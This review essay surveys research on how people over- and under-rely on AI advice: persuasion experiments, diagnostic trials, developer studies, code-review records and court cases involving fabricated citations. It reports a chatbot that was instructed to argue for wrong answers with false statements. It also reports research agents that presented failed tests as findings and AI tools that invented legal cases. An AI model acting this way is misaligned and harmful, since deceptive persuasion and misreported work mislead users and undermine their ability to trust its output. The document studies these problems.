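*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people adjust to an AI adviser's accuracy over several conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on their own and rated their confidence. Half the questions were about physics, and the rest covered probability, logic and general facts. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The researchers chose hard questions, and participants got about half right, no better than guessing.

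Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in a chat window and could change their answer after each conversation. The advisor was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for whichever answer the researchers assigned, using false statements if necessary. Depending on the group, it was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some groups learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others received no feedback.

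The table gives the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser previously right 4 times out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | 0 out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant right and confident (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
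| Participant right and confident (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback because the researchers randomly assigned its 420 participants to the feedback and no-feedback groups. The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so every adviser was now arguing for a wrong answer.

Suppose someone has no prior opinion of an adviser. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the chance that its next answer is right is 5 in 6 after four right answers out of four, and 1 in 6 after four wrong ones. People with calibrated trust would therefore follow an adviser that had always been right far more often than one that had always been wrong. With feedback, participants did (67% against 21%). Without feedback, they followed the adviser that had always been right 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong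 48% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their trust was therefore poorly calibrated, since they did not rely more on the more reliable adviser.

The 67% is also an overreliance rate. These participants gave up a right answer because an adviser argued against it. Their decision was reasonable because feedback had just shown them that the adviser had been right on all four previous questions, while they had been wrong on two of them despite feeling sure. Calibrated trust therefore does not protect people from a good tool's occasional mistake, and may even make them more likely to accept it.

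Participants without feedback did resist some false claims. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations of Experiment 3, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But resisting false claims did not make them more cautious with the always-wrong adviser in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

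Even people who recognise a bad adviser may keep following it. In Experiment 1, participants who had received feedback rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% took its answer to the final question. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure participants were. In Lee and See's terms, trust had fallen further than reliance. Participants also could not tell whether the adviser was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

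Experiment 4 compared advice from GPT-5 with advice from another participant. The participants were US adults recruited online, and all of them received feedback. When people disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record, they adopted the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50%. An AI that was right only half the time persuaded people 74% of the time in the first conversation and 55% in the last, while the rate for a similarly unreliable human fell only from 50% to 45%. Mistakes therefore seem to have reduced the AI's influence more than the human's, as algorithm aversion would predict, but people still followed the AI at least as often. The human advisers were not experts, and about half the time they had to argue against their own original answer.

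The result without feedback comes only from psychology undergraduates at one American university, who had no financial reason to answer correctly. In the first four conversations, they also couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one by how often it agreed with them, a clue that people often have in ordinary life. Half the questions were ones the participant had been confidently wrong about, so the good and bad advisers each agreed with them twice. An accountant can learn more about a chatbot's reliability from its disagreements with her about accounting, because most of her confident beliefs on the subject are probably right.

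No commercial chatbot is always wrong, but one can be nearly always wrong about a narrow subject. A user who asks only about that subject and never learns the right answers would be in much the same position as the participants in Experiment 2.

### What readers infer from an explanation

The probabilities that a language model assigns to possible answers give some indication of whether its chosen answer is right. Users don't normally see these probabilities and have to judge from the wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information users lose this way. They showed 301 people exam or trivia questions with explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

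The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the discrimination measure that Rabanser and colleagues used for AI agents, where guessing scores 0.5. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60, slightly better than guessing. On the exam questions, these readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. Across the three models, readers scored 0.54 at telling right from wrong with long explanations, and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of how sure it was. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. All three models are now old, but readers of any fluent answer face the same problem if its length and tone do not depend on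 whether it is right.

### Accepting wrong answers to solvable problems

Most participants in that study lacked the knowledge to check the answers, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used problems that people can solve by thinking them through. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

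Participants attempted seven such problems, and most could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, with a short explanation. In the first of three experiments, participants without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the problems.

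The next table covers only the problems on which participants consulted the chatbot. The final column is the sum of the two error rates, and accepting answers at random would again give 100%.

| Condition | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 79.8% | 7.3% | 87.1% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 74.6% | 19.7% | 94.3% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per problem | 72.3% | 32.6% | 104.9% |
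| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 80.0% | 12.4% | 92.4% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 57.7% | 7.8% | 65.5% |

Except in the last row, people were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Access to the chatbot also made them more confident. In Study 1, average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They build a wider theory around it, in which AI acts as a third system of thought beside intuition and deliberation. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Before You Think* that the theory faces significant challenges in its present form, and prefer a rival account.

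The experiments do not depend on the theory, but they don't show that people stopped thinking. The researchers recorded which answers participants gave, not how they reached them, so someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would count the same as someone who copied the answer. Many participants would also have made the tempting mistake without help, since people with no chatbot got 54% of the problems wrong. Access to a chatbot that gave the wrong answer raised that to about 69%. This increase of 14 percentage points is a better estimate of the harm than the 80% of wrong answers that people accepted.

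### Which remedies reduce both kinds of error

Making people more suspicious of every answer reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. In these experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones when the answers cited sources, or when people received both feedback and payment for accuracy.

| Remedy | Acceptance of wrong answers | Acceptance of right answers |
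|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Rises | Rises |
| Cited sources | Falls | Rises |
| Visible inconsistencies | Falls | Not tested |
| Several answers side by side | Not measured | Not measured |
| Doubt expressed in words | Probably falls | Probably falls, but less if the wording is accurate |
| Thinking first | Not tested directly | Not tested directly |
| Feedback with payment | Falls | Rises |

#### Explanations, sources and inconsistencies

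In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources.

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. People can check an explanation, but they may instead treat its fluency or mere presence as a sign of quality.

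Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced conversations with a bare message that stated the adviser's answer. Among people without feedback, in the early rounds where the adviser disagreed with them, the bare message changed minds 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, compared with 81% and 48% for conversations. Explanations led people to accept more wrong answers but many more right ones, so people became better at telling the two apart. These participants were already confident in their own answers, and people with nothing to compare an argument against may benefit less.

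Links to sources worked better. Kim and colleagues found that links made people more likely to accept right answers, though less so than explanations did, and less likely to accept wrong ones. A source lets users check the answer without relying on the tool's explanation. But they have to open the link, and an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite found that people rarely did. The source also has to support the answer, and sourcing problems were common in the European Broadcasting Union's test of news answers. Links in everyday products may therefore help less than they did in this experiment. Both explanations and sources made participants more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

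Some explanations contradicted themselves, as when a chatbot states that Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics three times and Tokyo twice, then concludes that Tokyo has hosted more often. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction than when it was consistent or missing. However, only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions may have made people suspicious. The comparison also covered only wrong answers, and a contradiction in the explanation for a right answer could lead people to reject that answer.

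#### Several answers side by side

Since a model can answer the same question differently each time, a product could show several answers and let users look for disagreement. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people either one answer from GPT-4 or ten at once, with and without colours marking similar passages. They found no statistically significant effect on trust, workload or how human the model seemed, but with so few participants they could have detected only a large effect. They measured trust with a questionnaire, not by counting which answers people accepted.

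In interviews, some participants took agreement among the answers as a sign that the answers were right. But a user who went with the majority would have been wrong on one of the study's own questions. In that puzzle, Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, Keira is the eldest in her family and Clarissa is the youngest in hers, so Clarissa must be the one with an elder brother. Eight of the ten answers began by naming Keira, though a user who read to the end would have seen that some of the eight contradicted themselves. Disagreement didn't always make participants suspicious. One participant, who had asked who invented the light bulb, thought the variety of answers showed how knowledgeable the model was.

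Comparing answers can still be useful when software does it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average discrimination score of 0.79 for a method that generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. That is about the same as the score for the internal confidence of the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested. A product could use this method to decide which answers to flag, so users wouldn't have to read ten versions of each.

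#### Doubt expressed in words

The wording of an AI answer strongly affects readers' confidence in it. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose with each step. To simulate a tool whose wording reflects its confidence, the researchers then analysed only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy. But the wording also influenced readers when it did not match, so a tool that words every answer as certain will mislead them.

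Honest wording did not help participants answer more exam questions correctly, possibly because a doubtful answer can still be the best choice on a multiple-choice exam. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right on a question with four options. For a reader who knows nothing about the subject, each of the other three options has only a 20% chance. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is most useful to someone who can look it up or ask a specialist.

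A warning also can't be more reliable than the model's knowledge of its own mistakes. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a model that is wrong 25% of the time has to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce that rate to 5%. Suppose the model instead gave 100 answers, 75 of them right, with a warning on each one it would have withheld, and its user rejected every answer with a warning. She would accept only about 2 of the 25 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of about 8%, but she would reject at least 37 of the 75 right ones, an underreliance rate of about 50%. She might accept those rates for a medicine dose, but probably not for a first draft of a letter.

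#### Thinking first

A common suggestion is to make people form their own view before they see the AI's. Jones and colleagues had all their participants do this, but it was not enough to protect them from wrong advice. In Experiment 3, people had already chosen the right answer with 95% confidence on average, yet the adviser persuaded 42% of those who conversed with it to change their answer. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether answering first helped.

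There is indirect evidence that thinking first might reduce overreliance on AI. Across all four experiments, the researchers estimated how often people would switch to the AI's answer at different levels of confidence in their own. Among people who started with the right answer, the estimate fell from 82% for those who were 50% confident to 60% for those who were 90% confident. Among people who started with a wrong answer, it fell only from 83% to 77%. If thinking first makes people surer of their right answers, it could therefore reduce overreliance without making them much less likely to let the AI correct their wrong ones.

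In Study 1, Shaw and Nave also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less and solved more of the problems on which it was wrong. But when they did consult it, they were not reliably less likely to follow its answers. These correlations are weak support for designing products that prompt users to think, because a prompt may not make people who dislike effortful thinking act like those who enjoy it.

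#### Feedback

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave told some participants after each problem whether their answer was correct. They also paid these participants $0.20 for each right answer and entered them in a $20 lottery. Acceptance of the chatbot's wrong answers fell from 80.0% to 57.7%, and rejection of its right answers fell from 12.4% to 7.8%. The researchers did not test feedback and payment separately, so either could have caused most of the change.

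Feedback probably helped these participants by showing them that the chatbot made mistakes, since its errors were random and had no pattern to learn. The money probably gave them a reason to work through the problems themselves. They could also check the answers by reasoning. The same feedback might do less for someone who asks about an unfamiliar medicine and can't check the answer.

Jones and colleagues tested feedback without payment and found that its effect depended on the adviser's record. In Experiment 3, feedback cut acceptance of a wrong answer from 48% to 21% when the adviser had always been wrong before. When the adviser had always been right, feedback raised acceptance of its wrong answer from 38% to 67%. Feedback on a tool's record therefore can't replace checking individual answers.

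Feedback is harder for a developer to add to a chatbot than a link or a warning, because someone has to know the right answer. In both sets of experiments, feedback arrived within moments and was always correct. An investor may wait years to find out whether a chatbot's advice was good, and even then the market may have affected the result more than the advice did. An employer could come closer to the experimental conditions by having staff practise on old cases with known outcomes, as long as the cases resemble the work they will later do with the tool.

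## Trials and workplace studies of professionals using AI

Most participants in the experiments on reliance answered questions outside their own field. Trials with consultants, doctors and software developers suggest that expertise helps, probably because professionals know enough about their work to spot more of an AI tool's mistakes, but that experts still make serious errors. They can misjudge what the tool can do or how much time it saves them. They can also fail to review its output, as some lawyers did before filing citations to invented cases. These errors don't always occur together, since a developer who checks every line of AI-written code may still be wrong about whether the tool made her faster.

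### Consultants and a misleading business case

The term "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. It came out as a working paper in 2023 and in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write good prompts.

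About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks to develop an idea for a new shoe, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster. Graders who did not know who had used AI rated the GPT-4 users' answers about 32% higher.

The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if a consultant simply gave it the instructions and the files.

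| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Rating for coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants knew this kind of problem well, since the firm uses similar cases to interview job applicants, and most could solve it without help. Consultants who received the overview were right least often, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. The same overview slightly improved the quality of people's answers on the shoe tasks, so it evidently helped them get better text out of the tool without teaching them when to doubt it.

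A manager might not catch the mistake, because wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 tended to be rated as better argued than right ones written without it. The graders did not know the right recommendation and judged only how clear, persuasive and well supported the argument was. Based on the researchers' estimates, the wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7 for coherence, and the right ones written without it scored about 6.

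The researchers tested only one task of this kind, and they chose it because GPT-4 did badly on it, so the fall in accuracy does not show how much of a consultant's normal work would suffer. The experiment also does not show whether the consultants believed GPT-4's analysis. Some may have found it convincing, while others may have doubted it but skipped the interview notes to finish sooner. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might solve this case but fail on another that looks no harder.

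### Doctors given correct and wrong advice

Training that covers AI's mistakes might work better than training in how to write prompts. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a summer 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

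Three doctors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group given error-free recommendations and 73.3% in the group given some flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the second. Only half of the second group's cases came with flawed recommendations. If that group did as well as the first on the other half, the flawed recommendations lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points in the cases that had them.

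Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the results cannot show whether it made them less vulnerable to flawed advice. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so the doctors given flawed advice might have done no better alone. However, the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

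#### Experience

Experience seems to protect professionals more than a short course does, at least in reading scans. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

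| Radiologist's experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists seem to have been better than their colleagues at telling good suggestions from bad ones. They were at least as accurate as their colleagues when the suggestion was right, so there is no sign that they resisted wrong suggestions simply by distrusting all of them. Even so, they rated more than half of the mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was wrong.

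The researchers made up the suggestions and chose how often they would be wrong, so the results don't show how often a real product would mislead a radiologist. The table also compares scores after wrong suggestions with scores after right ones. Radiologists given no suggestion might have scored somewhere in between, in which case wrong suggestions did less harm than the table implies.

Evidence from other areas of medicine is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with AI errors more often, and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI support than less experienced ones, though the studies disagreed.

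#### Good advice that doctors do not use

Expertise can also lead people to ignore a tool that is right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who could use a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

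If the doctors had adopted the model's answers, they would presumably have scored much higher. They may have relied on the model too little, which would fit a claim in the trade magazine Medical Economics that algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. But they may also have asked narrow questions and never seen the full answer that earned the model its high score. Written cases also favour a language model because they present the relevant facts in one place. In a clinic, a doctor first has to gather those facts by talking to and examining the patient.

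#### A warning from other models

The most useful nudge would make doctors doubt wrong advice without making them doubt good advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The numerical rating was an average of ratings from three language models of different families.

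Doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it cannot show which one helped. The overall score also combines sound and flawed recommendations, so a gain on the flawed ones could hide some loss from doctors unnecessarily doubting the sound ones.

Deliberate errors may be unusually easy for other models to catch, because a person inserted them and a model would not normally have given the resulting answer. Models sometimes make the same mistakes, as they did on the word puzzles described earlier. In those cases, three models could agree with a wrong diagnosis and give it a green light. A trial that used ChatGPT's natural errors would be a harder and more realistic test.

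### What AI researchers expected of AI agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from twelve of their coauthors, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy, before showing them any results. The forecasters knew how the experiment would work but not which research questions the agents would receive.

Two AI agents each had to answer the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so they could not find the answers online. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then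 graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, from 1 ("strong reject") to 6 ("strong accept"). The paper on personas received a 2 and the other a 1.

| Question to the forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will the paper earn at least a "weak accept"? | Median probability of 30% | No, for both papers |
| Will the agent find anything of interest to the original authors? | Median probability of 60% | Yes, minor findings |
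| Will the agent get stuck in errors it cannot resolve? | 9 of 11 expected it | No |
| Will the agent take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid? | 10 of 12 expected it | Yes |
| Will the final paper have obvious formatting faults? | 7 of 11 expected it | Yes, both exceeded the page limit |

The forecasters were most clearly wrong about engineering, where they were too pessimistic. The agents repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix one bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline and ask for more readable drafts. But the agents failed at the parts of research that call for judgement. They dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the failures as findings. One grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

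The two rejections are weak evidence about whether 30% was a good forecast. If every such paper had a 30% chance of acceptance, two papers would both be rejected 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). With a 10% chance of acceptance, that figure would be 81%, and with a 60% chance, 16%. The result therefore counts somewhat against a high chance of acceptance but is not enough to distinguish 30% from 10%. The two papers were also not fully independent tests, because the same model wrote both with the same software. When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw many of the same failures, which suggests that Opus 4.8 was not the only cause.

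The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. These facts could have made the grades or interpretations harsher, but the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance either. The forecasters' predictions varied widely, and they had reported low confidence in them, so they seem to have known how little they could foresee.

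### Developers who thought they were faster

A professional who uses a tool every day may still not know how much it helps. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR in which 16 software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

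Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed for tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut that time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

Doing the work barely corrected the developers' expectations, perhaps because nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so a developer can't tell whether she would have finished sooner on her own. The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 40%. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving the developers thought they had made.

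The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but considers the results unreliable because a growing number of developers declined to take part (METR, 2026). They did not want to do any of their work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the experiment will underestimate how much AI speeds developers up.

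METR thinks AI probably made developers faster in early 2026 than it had a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. The blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) warns against treating the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost, as some online posts have done. The developers' refusal to work without AI doesn't prove a boost either, because participants in the 2025 trial wrongly believed that AI made them faster.

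Medical students may also have difficulty judging whether AI helps them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 students and found that their diagnoses were more accurate on average when they used AI, with the weakest students improving most. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have noticed that AI had changed their answers, but not whether it had improved them. This is only indirect evidence, because the students rated AI's influence rather than its benefit.

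### When output grows faster than review

Even a team that trusts AI no more than it should may let mistakes through because it has too much to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the product. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

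| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

AI accounted for only part of the increase in output. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to their colleagues' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods produced smaller estimates, which the researchers think are too low because those methods miss gains that grow with use. Developers chose when to start using AI, so no method could fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of their own motivation.

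The effect on reviewers is clearer. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from about 11% before the target to about 32% by April 2026.

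A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it carefully and found no fault, trusted the automated review, or run out of time. He et al. could not observe which, so their study is evidence of less visible human review rather than of misplaced trust.

The researchers also found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. But these measures can miss security flaws, service failures and code that will be difficult to maintain. Reviewing less may have done little harm, or the harm may take longer to appear. The company also gave developers unlimited access to AI tools, so the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

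Records from other organisations suggest that review is becoming less thorough there too, and not only for AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People typically reviewed a smaller share of the AI-written ones, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for much of it. Over time, reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not AI had written it.

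Teams may adopt AI code review because they already have too much code to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found support for this in developer interviews, though its survey data could not establish whether the heavy workload or the AI review came first. In the survey, 79% of developers said they used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 89% said they checked whether the comments it posted were valid. Smaller shares, between 13% and 23%, let AI produce review comments on its own.

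People can catch an AI reviewer's false alarms by checking its comments, but they have to read the code itself to find faults the AI didn't mention. The reviewers in He's study no longer had time to do that for every change.

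## Court cases and consultancy reports in which AI errors went unchecked

A software company's records can show that a reviewer approved a change without comment, but not why. Courts can find out more, because a judge who discovers that a filing cites a nonexistent case can order the lawyer to explain how it got there, sometimes under oath. Published rulings now contain many of these explanations, which describe in detail how checking failed. But the people giving them face punishment, so they have good reason to prefer an innocent explanation.

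### Mata v. Avianca

The first widely publicised case was an injury claim against the airline Avianca in a New York federal court. One of the claimant's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, did his research with ChatGPT. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, records that the filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. When Avianca's lawyers and the judge questioned these citations, the claimant's lawyers submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

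Schwartz testified that he had wrongly believed ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own", according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. Yet he had looked for one of the cases, *Varghese*, and failed to find it. CaseBriefsCo's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* quotes his reasoning: "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere. Maybe it's unpublished."

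When Schwartz searched for cases ChatGPT had cited, he correctly found no match, but he assumed the cases were just hard to find. He assumed this because, like many of the users Zhang and colleagues interviewed, he saw ChatGPT as a "super searcher".

In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm in *Mata v. Avianca*. He wrote that matters would look quite different if they had admitted what they did soon after questions were first raised. In a footnote, he described how easily fake cases spread. The lawyers' defence counsel had accidentally listed three of them as authorities in a brief about the affair, then caught the mistake.

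### A database of more than 2,000 decisions

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, said in his blog post *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025) that he had been naive to expect the publicity to keep lawyers from making similar mistakes. The post is about a database in which Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had by then collected 116 cases. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. That is an increase of about five a day, although some may be older decisions that Charlotin learned of late.

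An entry in the database usually means that a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, though Charlotin also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. By Vaquill's count, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involve people who represented themselves, and 587 involve lawyers. The database marks only 116 of the entries involving lawyers as having led to a professional sanction.

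Entries involving American lawyers have still risen quickly, from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Most of these entries do not identify the tool. Of the 117 that do, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and between 30 and 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. A firm that banned only ChatGPT would therefore leave some of the risk in place.

Britain has far fewer known cases. The barrister Matthew Lee's count of suspected and confirmed cases reached 100 in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

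### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

Three years after *Mata*, lawyers could buy AI products marketed as able to check citations as well as find them. Judge Failla's February 2026 opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC* includes one lawyer's account of using several at once. Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued Affable Avenue and others for trademark infringement. In June 2025, Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claim. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist.

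Feldman explained his method at a hearing, under oath. He could have checked his citations at a bar association library, which offered the standard legal databases Westlaw and Lexis, but he said he did not have time to go. Instead he searched vLex, a research tool with some AI features, and then Google. Once he had a draft, he put it through three rounds of automated review:

1. He ran some of his arguments through vLex.
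2. He used another AI product, Paxton AI, to check the citations.
3. He ran the brief through AI once more.

He admitted that he had never fully checked the citations himself. He suggested that the automated review had introduced the errors and that he had mistaken them for corrections.

Judge Failla found this part of his account incoherent and did not believe it. She concluded that AI had invented the cases and that Feldman had not verified them. So it is uncertain whether the three rounds happened as he described. She added that even if his whole story were true, he would have broken the rules by citing cases he had not read.

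Repeated AI review counts as verification only if at least one round compares every citation with a database of real cases and the lawyer then reads those cases. Otherwise, each round may only produce another plausible text. In Feldman's version, the review made things worse because he trusted changes he had not examined.

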